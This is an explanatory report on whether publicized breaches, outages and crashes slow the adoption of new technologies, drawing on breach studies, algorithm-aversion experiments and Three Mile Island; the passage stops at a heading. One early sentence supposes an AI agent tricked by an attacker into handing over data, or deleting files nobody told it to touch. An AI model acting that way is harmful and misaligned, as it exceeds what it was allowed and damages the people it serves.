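# Do publicized security failures slow the adoption of new automated technologies?

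## What does it mean for a failure to slow adoption, and how can one tell?

A publicized failure, or incident, is a widely known breach, theft, outage, crash or unauthorized action by a system. Examples include thieves emptying online bank accounts, hackers draining a cryptocurrency exchange, an outage at a cloud provider taking websites offline, and a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Many people expect incidents to slow a technology's adoption, that is, how many people or organizations use it and how much they use it. Researchers in economics, information systems and marketing have tested this on older technologies. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in software or on the internet with little human direction at each step.

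Fear of a technology and use of it often rise together. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 33% of US adults used AI chatbots in 2024 and 49% did in February 2026, though Pew reworded the question in between. In the 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 84% of the nearly 50,000 developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76% a year before, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-written code fell from 43% to 33%. Sometimes fear jumps and then stays level while use climbs. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022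 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in 2026.

These figures don't rule out that fear keeps some people away. *Analyzing Persistent Impact of Cybercrime on the Societal Level* (Riek, Abramova and Böhme, 2017) found that in European Union surveys, concern about cybercrime grew along with online banking and shopping. The paper notes that a growing service has more users who can worry about it, and that fear may change behavior only after a lag. When it modeled individual answers instead of national totals, people who perceived more risk were more inclined to avoid those services. Total use can still rise if usefulness, price or an employer's orders increase it more than fear reduces it. People also stay away for reasons other than fear. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked the half of US adults who do not use chatbots why they don't, and six in ten named lack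 of interest as a major reason, more than named privacy or accuracy.

### Brakes, warning shots and four possible effects

A brake is an incident that makes adoption or deployment slower than it would otherwise have been. Deployment pace is how fast suppliers or operators put more of a technology into service. A warning shot is an incident that leads developers or governments to act against larger future harms of the same kind. Many incidents are neither, but some are both, as when a crash leads a regulator to suspend permits and rewrite the safety rules. A theft that makes banks add a second login step while customers keep signing up is a warning shot but not a brake. If customers stay away and nobody fixes anything, the incident is only a brake.

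Suppose hackers steal coins from a cryptocurrency exchange. Some of the victims may close their accounts, and the exchange may shrink further as customers who lost nothing move to a competitor. Cryptocurrency as a whole may grow more slowly because people who were about to buy their first coins decide against it. Regulators may introduce new licensing rules, or other exchanges may adopt safer storage. If everyone who leaves the exchange opens an account elsewhere, the company is ruined but adoption has not changed. Economists call the effect of one company's failure on its rivals, or on the whole technology, a spillover, and in this case the spillover helps the rivals. Even large customer losses at one company are therefore poor evidence that adoption of a technology has slowed.

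The kind of failure also matters. A security breach is an attack on the system, while a safety accident results from a malfunction or an operator's mistake. The victims of a breach are usually customers, who typically lose money or data and can decide for themselves whether to stay. A crash can kill a bystander who never chose the technology, and a gatekeeper often decides what happens next. A gatekeeper is a body, usually a regulator, that can halt a technology by withdrawing permission to operate.

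Most self-driving car crashes involve no attacker, so strictly speaking they are not security failures. They are still worth including as the best-known case of an automated system doing physical harm in public through its own decisions. AI agents can fail with or without an attacker. For example, an attacker can trick an agent into handing over data, or the agent can delete files that nobody told it to touch.

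### The S-curve and the counterfactual

Use of a new technology typically follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people remain to adopt it. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* surveys the explanations. The most common is the epidemic model, in which lack of information limits the spread and people learn about the technology from existing users. In the main alternative, the probit model, firms have different goals and abilities, so the technology becomes worth having for some earlier than for others. In the epidemic model, bad news about an incident would spread through the same channels as good news, and would also tell people that the technology exists. In the probit model, an incident would raise the threshold for adopting, and firms that were close to it would wait.

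When adoption follows an S-curve, its percentage growth rate falls even without a security failure. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate at any moment is the starting rate multiplied by the share of eventual users who have not yet joined. A technology that starts out growing at 40% a year grows at about 18% a year when half of its eventual users have it, and at about 7% when four-fifths do. An incident near the middle of the curve will therefore appear to have slowed adoption even if it changed nobody's decision.

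To tell whether an incident slowed adoption, one would have to compare actual adoption with what would have happened without the incident, which nobody can observe. Rising adoption does not prove that the incident had no effect, since adoption might otherwise have risen faster. The people it deterred are also hard to find, because someone who never opens an account does not appear in the usage data. In *Measuring the Influence of Perceived Cybercrime Risk on Online Service Avoidance*, Riek, Böhme and Moore attribute a substantial part of cybercrime's cost to society to online services going unused.

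A drop in adoption after a failure doesn't prove that the failure caused it, either. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the US nuclear industry then stagnated for decades. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, caution against blaming the accident, because the industry already had serious economic troubles and 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reply that even more cancellations came between 1979 and 1984. Between 1980 and 1984, utilities abandoned 32 reactors already under construction, compared with three before the accident. To estimate what would have happened without the accident, Poberejsky and Gex built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that stands in for the United States. They concluded that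 the United States could have had about 200 more reactors today.

Poberejsky and Gex are probably right that the accident mattered, because the cancellations of half-built reactors are hard to explain by the earlier troubles alone. Their figure of 200 is less certain, because a synthetic control attributes to the accident any difference between the United States and the other countries that arose after 1979. That can include the effects of the slow growth in power demand and the cost overruns they describe.

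### Three research designs

A natural experiment is a real event that affects some people and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Scotland, which set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018 while England did not. Researchers compared alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries before and after the change. Incidents create similar groups when a breach exposes one bank's customers but not another's, or when an outage hits only one region.

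Difference-in-differences is the usual way to do the arithmetic. The researcher takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the unaffected group over the same period:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

If monthly logins rise by 2% at a bank that suffered a breach and by 7% at a similar bank that did not, the breach is estimated to have reduced growth by five percentage points, even though logins rose at both. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* compares digital and cash payments at an Indian food delivery platform. Digital payments fell 9% relative to cash after a breach and recovered within three months.

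The subtraction gives the right answer only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the incident. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) stress in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* that nobody can test this assumption, because it concerns how the affected group would have fared otherwise. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, which provides some evidence but not proof. Wang and colleagues give an example using US counties whose states raised the minimum wage in 2007. A simple estimate suggests that the increase cut teen employment by 2.77%. But the same calculation for 2006, before the increase, gives a drop of 3.9%, which shows that employment in the two groups of counties was already diverging.

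Publicity also makes the effect of a breach harder to measure. Schlackl and Pethig (2024) observe in *Reactions to data breaches that pose (no) risk* that breach studies generally have no true control group of people who know nothing of the breach. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among non-victims from the change among victims, so if the news frightens both groups equally, the estimate leaves out that shared reaction. The method is therefore good at showing whether victims leave, but it can entirely miss a slowdown in adoption of the whole technology. To detect such a slowdown, researchers have to compare whole countries, or one technology with another, and those comparisons are much rougher.

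An event study measures how far prices or volumes depart from their expected path around the date of an event. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes the version for share prices, which assumes that prices in a rational market reflect news immediately. The researcher estimates from an earlier period how a company's shares normally move, calculates the expected return for the days around the announcement, and subtracts it from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return, and its sum over the chosen days is the estimated effect. The same procedure works on trading volumes or daily user counts where companies publish them.

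### Share prices and stated intentions

Most event studies of security failures use share prices, which are a weak measure of adoption. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) found that shares fell by an average of 3.07% over a seven-day window across 54 incidents that US companies had disclosed as material. The spread among the companies was about three times the average fall. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) summarizes older research in which shares typically fell by 0.8% to 2.3% in the days around an incident. It also mentions a comparison of matched companies in which losses reached 15% to 18% within a year, though other influences are difficult to rule out over so long a period.

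Even a precise estimate of how a security failure affects share prices would not show whether it slowed adoption. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the share-price method measures what the market expects an incident to cost, requires companies with traded shares, and misses every breach that a company never announced. Investors may be expecting fines, lawsuits or a repair bill. They may also be expecting customers to move to a competitor, in which case the shares fall even though the technology keeps all its users.

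Surveys of what people intend to do have a different weakness, because intentions predict behavior, but imperfectly. Morwitz reached this conclusion about sales in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, after reviewing 60 years of research. Still, for products already on the market, *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) found that intentions can forecast sales better than simply extrapolating past sales. Those were ordinary buying decisions, however, and a survey taken just after an incident reaches people when they are most alarmed. In research on a real breach described in Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches*, trust dropped and feelings of violation spiked, but both effects had largely disappeared within six months. A survey asking the victims in the first week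 whether they would leave would have mostly measured their temporary feelings.

### How much delay does a loss cause?

Even a well-measured loss of users has to be converted into a delay before one can tell whether the incident slowed adoption much. Suppose a technology is still early on its S-curve, with use growing by 40% a year, and set its use on the day of the incident at 100.

| What the incident does | Use after 1 year | Use after 5 years |
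|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 | 538 |
| 9% dip, recovered in three months | 140 | 538 |
| Permanent 9% loss of level, same growth afterwards | 127 | 489 |
| Growth falls for good from 40% to 30% a year | 130 | 371 |

A dip in use causes no lasting delay if users later make up all of it. If use drops 9% and never makes up the loss, but growth continues at 40% a year, the technology stays behind its old path by the time it takes to grow from 91 to 100. That time is ln(1/0.91) / ln(1.4), or 0.28 years, about 3.4 months. A fall in the growth rate from 40% to 30% causes a much longer delay because the loss compounds. After five years, use is 31% lower than it would have been, since (1.3/1.4)⁵ is about 0.69. Starting from 100, use would have reached 538 by then, but at the lower rate it reaches that level about 17 months later.

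The three kinds of damage are easy to confuse on a chart of total use. With the permanent loss of level, use is back at 100 after 3.4 months, so a reader would probably call it a recovery. The fall in growth is even harder to notice early. Three months after the incident, it has lowered use by less than 2%, far less than the 9% dip that has no lasting effect.

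## Why might one failure put people off a whole technology?

When thieves empty accounts at one bank, the customers of other banks lose nothing. Unless a regulator or supplier steps in, the theft can slow online banking as a whole only if some of those customers, or people about to sign up, decide their own money is at risk too. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, explains why they might. People react both to the harm an accident did and to what it seems to reveal about future risk, which researchers call its signal value.

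In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) write that a train wreck that kills many people may disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar. They contrast this with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or genetic engineering laboratory, which may do far less harm but still alarm the public if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the hazard and that worse will follow.

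Being put off a technology by one failure can be reasonable, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone estimates a technology's risk by dividing its known serious failures by its years of use. Another failure tomorrow would raise the estimate from 1 a year to 1.01 for a technology with 100 failures in 100 years, but from 1 to 2 for a technology with one failure in one year. On this reasoning, a failure should deter the most people while a technology is young. An old technology can still frighten people if it fails in a way nobody had seen before, because its long record is then weak evidence about the new danger.

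People hear of most failures from others, such as scientists, journalists, activists, public agencies and friends, who each select part of the news and interpret it before passing it on. This can change how serious the risk seems, a process Kasperson and colleagues call the social amplification of risk. Heavy coverage, open disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and frightening associations can all make the risk look larger. The public's reaction then leads to effects such as lost sales, new rules and higher insurance costs, which can spread from one company to its industry and even to other technologies. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by over 25%, regardless of who had made it.

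The same process can make a risk look smaller. Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that drew little public interest. The theory is hard to test because it can accommodate both public alarm and public indifference. They presented the theory as an early framework and left open whether it could predict anything. Experiments support parts of it. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave readers invented news stories about public meetings. In the first two of their three experiments, readers perceived more risk when the story described distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same.

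### Do people give up on algorithms faster than on people?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done, based on their application data. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 applicants along with the true results, another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or on their own.

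Participants who had seen the model forecast were less likely to bet on it, even though it was the better forecaster. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform. The 610 who saw the model do better were still among the least likely to choose it. The human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and nearly twice as large when ranking US states by airline passengers. The preference for human forecasts also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, so it was not just vanity.

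Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it more than seeing their own errors lowered their confidence in themselves. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among participants who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without any experience and 2.47 after seeing their own errors, a difference small enough to be chance. Unrealistic expectations of the model don't fully explain this, because people also expected too much of themselves. In the largest study, participants with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17, but the model managed 6 and people about 2. A more likely reason is that participants rated humans as better at learning from mistakes. If people believe that a model will keep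 making the same error, each error is stronger evidence of how it will perform in the future.

People don't necessarily distrust algorithms at first. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people were more likely to follow the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes research in which people often expected near-perfect performance from algorithms, then lost trust in them faster after errors, regardless of how serious the errors were.

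The newest experiments use conversational AI and give less support to the idea of a general aversion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, and an assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. In a separate comparison, participants relied on AI advisors more than on human ones (83% versus 65%).

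For most users, news of an incident takes the place of that feedback. They may keep relying on a system whose failures they don't notice, and a widely reported failure may be the first error they learn about. Jones and colleagues also found that a good record helped AI advisors more than it helped human ones. They compared perfect advisors with advisors that had been right half the time, so a mixed record also hurt AI advisors more, which is consistent with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues.

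In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 45.1% of participants from the general public and 44.4% of those from the US Military Academy at West Point failed to follow correct algorithmic advice. The paper cautions that some of them may have been confident in their first answer, so refusing the advice doesn't necessarily show distrust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly. An operator that adds an approval step or an undo button after an incident may therefore keep users who would otherwise have left.

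### Does one algorithm's failure count against the others?

One system's failure can slow the adoption of a whole technology if people expect other systems to fail too, instead of switching to one of them. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether people do this in *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. One study used a true story from Arkansas, where a woman with cerebral palsy had her home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the rest read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky would make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained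 in technology, though each group read a different story.

Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference and trace it to a belief that algorithms are much alike. Participants rated algorithms doing such work as more similar to one another than people doing it (5.60 versus 4.46). When the researchers told participants that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common, the gap in expected errors nearly disappeared (4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person). It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

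In another of their experiments, participants read about wrongly calculated benefits and were told that an algorithm, a person or a brand was responsible. They expected another algorithm to fail more (5.14) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). Blaming "AI" in a headline may therefore do more damage to the whole technology than blaming a named company, even if the facts are the same.

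The experiments are weaker evidence that people stay away. In three studies, participants were less willing to apply for a public service after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's, by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. But all of them had read about a failure, so the studies don't show how willing they would have been without one. Some people may dislike having an algorithm handle their claim whatever its record. In Longoni and colleagues' analysis, the expectation of further errors accounted for only about 25% to 30% of the difference in willingness, which suggests that this dislike matters.

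Other researchers have found similar spillovers. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two experiments in which participants who saw one AI do harm extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more strongly than they extended it from one human to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect found by de Santana and colleagues, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. The spillover in attitudes is fairly well established, but how long it lasts is much less clear, because the main experiments measured it in a single session. Participants also had no employer telling them to use the system and no friends who used it without trouble.

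### How a failure can slow a technology

Frightening users is one of four ways an incident can slow adoption. Frightened users may close accounts, use a service less or never sign up. This effect is weak where users have little choice. Longoni and colleagues point out that people generally cannot choose whether an algorithm or a person calculates their benefits, although they can decide not to apply.

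An operator may also switch a system off while it looks for the fault, or postpone an expansion, even if customers still want the service. If growth stops for three months and then resumes at its old rate, adoption stays three months behind where it would have been unless the operator later catches up. An operator may also keep the system running but restrict what it can do, which reduces use without reducing the number of users.

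Investors and insurers can pull back after a failure because they expect lawsuits, repairs or tighter rules. Higher premiums make every deployment more expensive, and an operator that needs insurance to run may have to stop if no insurer will cover it. A loss of investment takes longer to show up, since companies can spend the money they already have. By the time launches become less frequent, the incident may be a year old, and it will be hard to rule out other causes.

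Gatekeepers can restrict or ban a technology regardless of how many people want it. They may respond to the incident itself or to public pressure, and their rules can bind companies that had no part in the failure, as happened to the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. This is how a fairly small amount of physical harm can cause the longest delay. But it requires a gatekeeper with the legal power to act, and many software products have no such gatekeeper.

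### How a failure can leave adoption unchanged or speed it up

A data breach at one company can also hurt its rivals. Martin, Borah and Palmatier found this in *Data Privacy* (2017), using an event study of breaches affecting 414 public companies. More severe breaches did more damage to the breached company but helped its rivals. One plausible explanation is that a minor breach mainly makes investors think the whole industry has a weakness, while a severe one drives enough customers to rivals to make up for that.

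The study relies on share prices, so it cannot show how many customers moved or whether they kept using the technology. Customers who leave a small bank may move to a larger one and still bank online, or they may give up online banking and go back to paying in cash. The Swiss cheese recall shows that rivals can lose too when buyers don't distinguish between producers.

An incident can also prompt the failed company, and others with the same defect, to fix it. Kasperson and colleagues noted that public alarm can trigger changes that reduce a risk, and that a lack of alarm can delay them. The fix may remove people's reason for avoiding the technology, though it can add costs or inconvenience, such as a second login step.

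Compensation reduces users' losses without making failures less common. A bank customer who expects a refund has less to fear from theft. The company pays instead, and may raise prices or withdraw the service if refunds become too expensive. Money is also a poor remedy for an injury or for leaked medical records.

Publicity about a failure can even bring in users, because a report of a theft or crash also tells people what the technology does. The epidemic model of adoption implies that this effect should be largest for technologies few people have heard of and small for those everybody already knows.

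### What each route predicts

Several routes can produce the same dip in total use. They differ in who acts first, who loses users and how the dip ends.

| Route | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|
| Users withdraw | Sign-ups or use fall at companies that had no failure, while the service remains available |
| Operators pause | Service shrinks from the day of the operator's decision, while demand holds up |
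| Investors or insurers retreat | Funding falls or premiums rise first, and launches become rarer months or years later |
| Gatekeepers restrict | Use falls when an order takes effect, and only where the gatekeeper has authority |
| Customers move to rivals | The failed company's losses match its rivals' gains, and total use stays on its path |
| Defects are fixed | The same kind of failure becomes rarer per user, and use recovers after the repair |
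| Victims receive compensation | Victims who get their money back stay more often than victims who do not |
| Publicity attracts users | Searches and sign-ups rise after the news, mostly where few people knew the technology |

The total number of users can stay flat because two of these routes cancel each other out, for example when cautious people leave while publicity brings in others. Figures for separate companies, regions and groups of users are therefore more informative than the total. If signal value drives users away, the losses should shrink as a technology ages and similar failures repeat, and grow again when a failure reveals a danger people had not known about.

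## What do customers do after a breach of their own data?

In a 2016 KPMG survey of 448 US consumers, 19% said they would abandon a retailer entirely over a hack, and another 33% said that fear for their personal information would keep them away for more than three months, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Nearly 20 Percent of Consumers Would Abandon Cyber-Hacked Retailer, Study Finds*. If people did as they said, a hacked retailer would lose about half its customers for more than three months. Researchers have also used transaction records, website logs and repeated surveys to track what customers did after real breaches. Most found a smaller reaction that faded within months.

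### Payments and purchases

In May 2017 the Indian restaurant and food delivery company Zomato announced that hackers had taken the names, email addresses and protected passwords of 17 million users, but no payment details. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* reports that digital payments fell 9% relative to cash after the breach and recovered within three months. Customers who no longer trusted Zomato with a digital payment could keep ordering and pay in cash.

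The 9% figure may overstate the reaction, because each payment switched from digital to cash counts twice, as one fewer digital payment and one more cash payment. If customers had been making 100 payments of each kind, switching about five from digital to cash would lower the ratio of digital to cash payments by 9%. *Privacy versus Convenience* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, estimated a fall of 4.6% to 7.5%, which also disappeared within three months.

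Comparing payment methods cannot detect customers who stopped ordering altogether, so *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* also examines how many people joined and left Zomato. Both numbers changed only slightly and briefly. People who mostly paid digitally were less likely to quit, even though they switched to cash for a while. Zomato therefore lost few customers to the breach, but the breach reduced digital payment on the platform for up to three months. Breaches at a national bank and an online grocery store had even weaker effects.

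Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, studied a retailer that sold through several channels. Hackers had taken the data of some of its customers, and those customers' spending fell relative to that of the others. Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026), in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, put the fall at 32% and describe it as short-lived.

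Customers also moved from the breached channel to the retailer's other channels. Janakiraman and colleagues present this as good for the retailer, because the other channels absorb part of the loss. It would be worse for the adoption of a technology if customers left a breached website and went back to the shops. The retailer's most loyal customers cut their spending less than the others did.

In *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, Molitor found the same pattern after a much larger breach, at a hospitality company that exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

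### A breach that could end a marriage

The exposure of an email address posed little risk to Zomato's customers, but users of Ashley Madison, a matchmaking site for people seeking extramarital affairs, had much more to lose. Hackers announced that they had downloaded detailed personal information on every user, including credit card data and the kinds of affair they preferred. Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019) describes a study of 43,000 paying male users in the United States, 67% of whom were married or otherwise attached.

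The breach affected every user at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. In *When the Data Are Out*, Turjeman and Feinberg (2024) built a comparison group from men who had joined earlier. For example, they compared the eleventh week of a man who joined ten weeks before the announcement with the eleventh week of men who had reached that point before the breach. Comparing the same week of membership matters because activity on such a site changes over time even without a breach. They also matched men whose earlier activity had followed a similar pattern. The estimated changes, in percentage points, were as follows.

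| Share of users who | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted photos | +2.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Searched for other users | −0.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Sent messages | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |

Roughly 25% to 35% of the men searched in a given week, so a fall of 3.4 percentage points means about one in ten men who would have searched did not. Michigan News calls the fall in activity surprisingly modest, given the nature of the site and the heavy media coverage. Married men reacted more strongly. Men who kept their photos private reacted less, perhaps because they wrongly assumed the privacy setting had protected them from the hackers.

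*When the Data Are Out* reports "hints" of a return to normal by the third week, but the weekly figures give this little support. By then, messaging had recovered slightly and searching had not recovered at all. Photo deletion had stopped, but this is weak evidence of a return to normal because a user can delete a photo only once. An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate, which Turjeman and Feinberg considered the least consistent of the methods they tested, put the third-week falls in searching and messaging at about 7 points each, slightly larger than in the second week. The study is good evidence that even a very damaging breach did not empty the site within three weeks, but it leaves unclear how long the reaction lasted.

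### Trust, fear and actual use

Behavior can return to normal while people remain angry or afraid. Schlackl and colleagues looked for this pattern among Facebook users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A personality quiz app, built with the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, had collected 87 million records from the 270,000 Facebook users who logged into it and from their friends. Newspapers reported this in March 2018, and on April 9 Facebook began telling users whether the app had taken their data.

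Schlackl and colleagues surveyed 380 US users just before the notices went out and again about two weeks later. Of these, 104 turned out to be victims. On seven-point scales, the victims' trust in Facebook fell by 0.23 points relative to the other users, and their intention to keep using it fell by 0.24. Their feelings of violation rose by 0.41 points relative to the others, mostly because the others calmed down while the victims stayed as upset as before.

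Six months after the notices, the researchers surveyed 183 of the same people and found no statistically significant difference between victims and non-victims. But only 52 of them were victims, so the survey could easily have missed a small lasting effect. The victims' trust had fully caught up with other users'. Their sense that Facebook had broken its obligations to them was still an estimated 0.31 points higher than other users', about half the gap at two weeks, though this remaining difference could be due to chance.

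The comparison also starts three weeks after the scandal broke, when both victims and non-victims had had time to hear about it, so it leaves out any reaction the two groups shared. Figures for total use do not show whether such a reaction occurred, because market researchers reported that Facebook lost 15 million US users, while Facebook said its user numbers kept growing.

On December 19, 2013, the US retailer Target announced that hackers might have gained access to data on 40 million credit and debit card accounts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston was already surveying consumers about the security of different ways to pay, which allowed a rough test of whether news of a breach lowers use of a whole technology. In *Did the Target Data Breach Change Consumer Assessments of Payment Card Security?*, Greene and Stavins (2016) compared the 1,808 people who answered before the news with the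 100 who answered after.

Among those who answered before the news of the breach, 37% rated their personal information as secure or very secure with debit cards, compared with 23% of those who answered after. The later group was younger and differed in other ways, but after adjusting for these differences, Greene and Stavins still found that it rated debit cards 11.3% lower relative to other payment methods. The later group also rated credit cards lower, but it had already done so in an earlier survey, so the news probably does not explain that difference.

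Debit cards' share of consumers' monthly payments barely changed, from 31.1% in the fall of 2013 to 30.8% a year later, a difference small enough to be chance. Among people who answered in both years, the average security rating of debit cards fell from 3.14 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Some of the worry therefore seems to have lasted, although other news during the year may have contributed to it.

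These results are weak evidence about the people who answered after the breach, because only 49 of them took the 2014 survey. There was also no unaffected country or technology to show what card use would have been without the breach. Still, a large effect is unlikely. An earlier model of payment choice implied that an 11.3% lower rating would reduce the debit card's share of payments by only about 0.02 percentage points, a change too small for a survey of this size to detect. Greene and Stavins also cite Dutch research by Anneke Kosse, which found that newspaper reports of card fraud lowered debit card use for a single day.

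### Why do the reactions fade?

The Zomato study attributes its results to convenience. Customers who pay in cash to avoid a small risk need to have cash for every order, while their fear fades if nothing bad happens. This explanation fits the finding that people who relied most on digital payment were less likely to quit. It applies better to breaches of harmless data than to breaches in which customers lose money.

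Another explanation is switching costs, meaning the money, effort or contacts people lose by leaving. To test this, Schlackl and colleagues asked 653 participants to imagine a breach at an invented social network. Some read that most of their friends used only that network and that they had a lot of content there, while others read that their friends were spread over several networks. The first group was more willing to stay, by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, but also reported more inner conflict about it.

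Both groups took a second survey some days later. Feelings of violation had eased more among those who were free to leave, although the researchers had thought that people who felt trapped might talk themselves into liking the network again. The paper suggests that those who were free to leave noticed they were still using the network and concluded that the breach could not have bothered them much. On this evidence, switching costs help explain why people stay after a breach, but they don't explain why feelings of violation ease. However, the participants were only imagining the breach, and even those told that six months had passed answered the second survey less than two weeks after the first.

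Compensation seems to matter less than companies might expect. The University of Arkansas' *After a Data Breach, How Should Companies Respond?* reports that an apology was enough and that adding compensation did not change customers' attitudes. Facebook offered its users no compensation at the time, and most of the difference between victims and others disappeared anyway. But research on a 2011 breach of Sony's PlayStation Network found that compensation helped when it met customers' expectations.

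Protection against financial loss may be more important than a gift afterwards. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50 in most cases. For debit cards, the limit is $50 only if the customer reports the problem within two business days, and after 60 days there is no limit. Greene and Stavins suggest that this difference may be one reason the Target news hurt the ratings of debit cards more than those of credit cards.

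People may also stay because they think competitors are no safer. The evidence for this is indirect, because the survey in the Facebook study had no question about how safe people considered other networks. Those who had been through earlier breaches felt at least as violated as the others, but their intention to keep using Facebook did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Schlackl and colleagues think these people had come to terms with breaches. If people do believe that all providers are alike, those who need the service will stay, while those who can do without it have a reason to give up the technology altogether.

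Customers can also reduce their risk without leaving. Zomato's customers paid in cash, and Ashley Madison's users deleted photos. Taxpayers cannot easily switch to another tax agency, but *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (Mikhed and Vogan, 2017) found that after hackers breached South Carolina's in 2012, some victims monitored their credit files or froze access to them. The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* describes a survey in which some customers kept using a website but gave it false personal details or removed their card data. The most fearful customers, however, tended to stop using the site. Average use can therefore return to normal even if a small group has left for good.

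Molitor suggests that the hospitality company's revenue may have recovered because some customers took little notice of the breach. If so, the recovery is weak evidence of how customers would react to a failure they could not ignore, such as one that emptied their bank accounts.

### People who never joined

Most of these studies follow people who were already customers. The retailer study compares one group of customers with another. Turjeman and Feinberg tracked men who had joined Ashley Madison before the breach, and they describe the site as mature and stable. The Facebook study surveyed account holders when Facebook had about 222 million users in the United States. None of these samples would include someone who read about one of these breaches and decided never to sign up.

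Studies of existing users miss the people a breach deters from joining. This matters little for a mature service, which few people are still joining, but it can matter a great deal for a young one. Suppose a breach deters a quarter of the people who would have joined over the next year, while every existing user stays, so that a study of existing users would find no effect. A mature service with 100 users that would have gained 4 ends the year with 103 instead of 104. A young service with 100 users that would have gained 40 ends it with 130 instead of 140, and the gap widens every year if its growth stays that low.

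Two of the studies do include possible newcomers. Greene and Stavins used a representative sample of US adults and found no significant change in how many had credit or debit cards. But debit cards were already the most popular way to pay, so few people were still deciding whether to get one. The Zomato figures are more informative because they include the number of new customers, which dipped only slightly and briefly. This is the best evidence that a breach doesn't necessarily scare off newcomers, though it comes from one company that lost no payment data. People deciding whether to trust a new service with their savings might react very differently.

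## Did fraud and phishing hold back online banking?

Online banking lets customers move their savings with a login, so a thief who gets the login may be able to move the savings too. Thieves often get logins by phishing, which means sending messages that seem to come from a bank and ask for the password. By 2006, after a run of data breaches and phishing attacks, market researchers were warning that Americans were losing confidence in online banking.

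### The forecasts of 2006 and 2007

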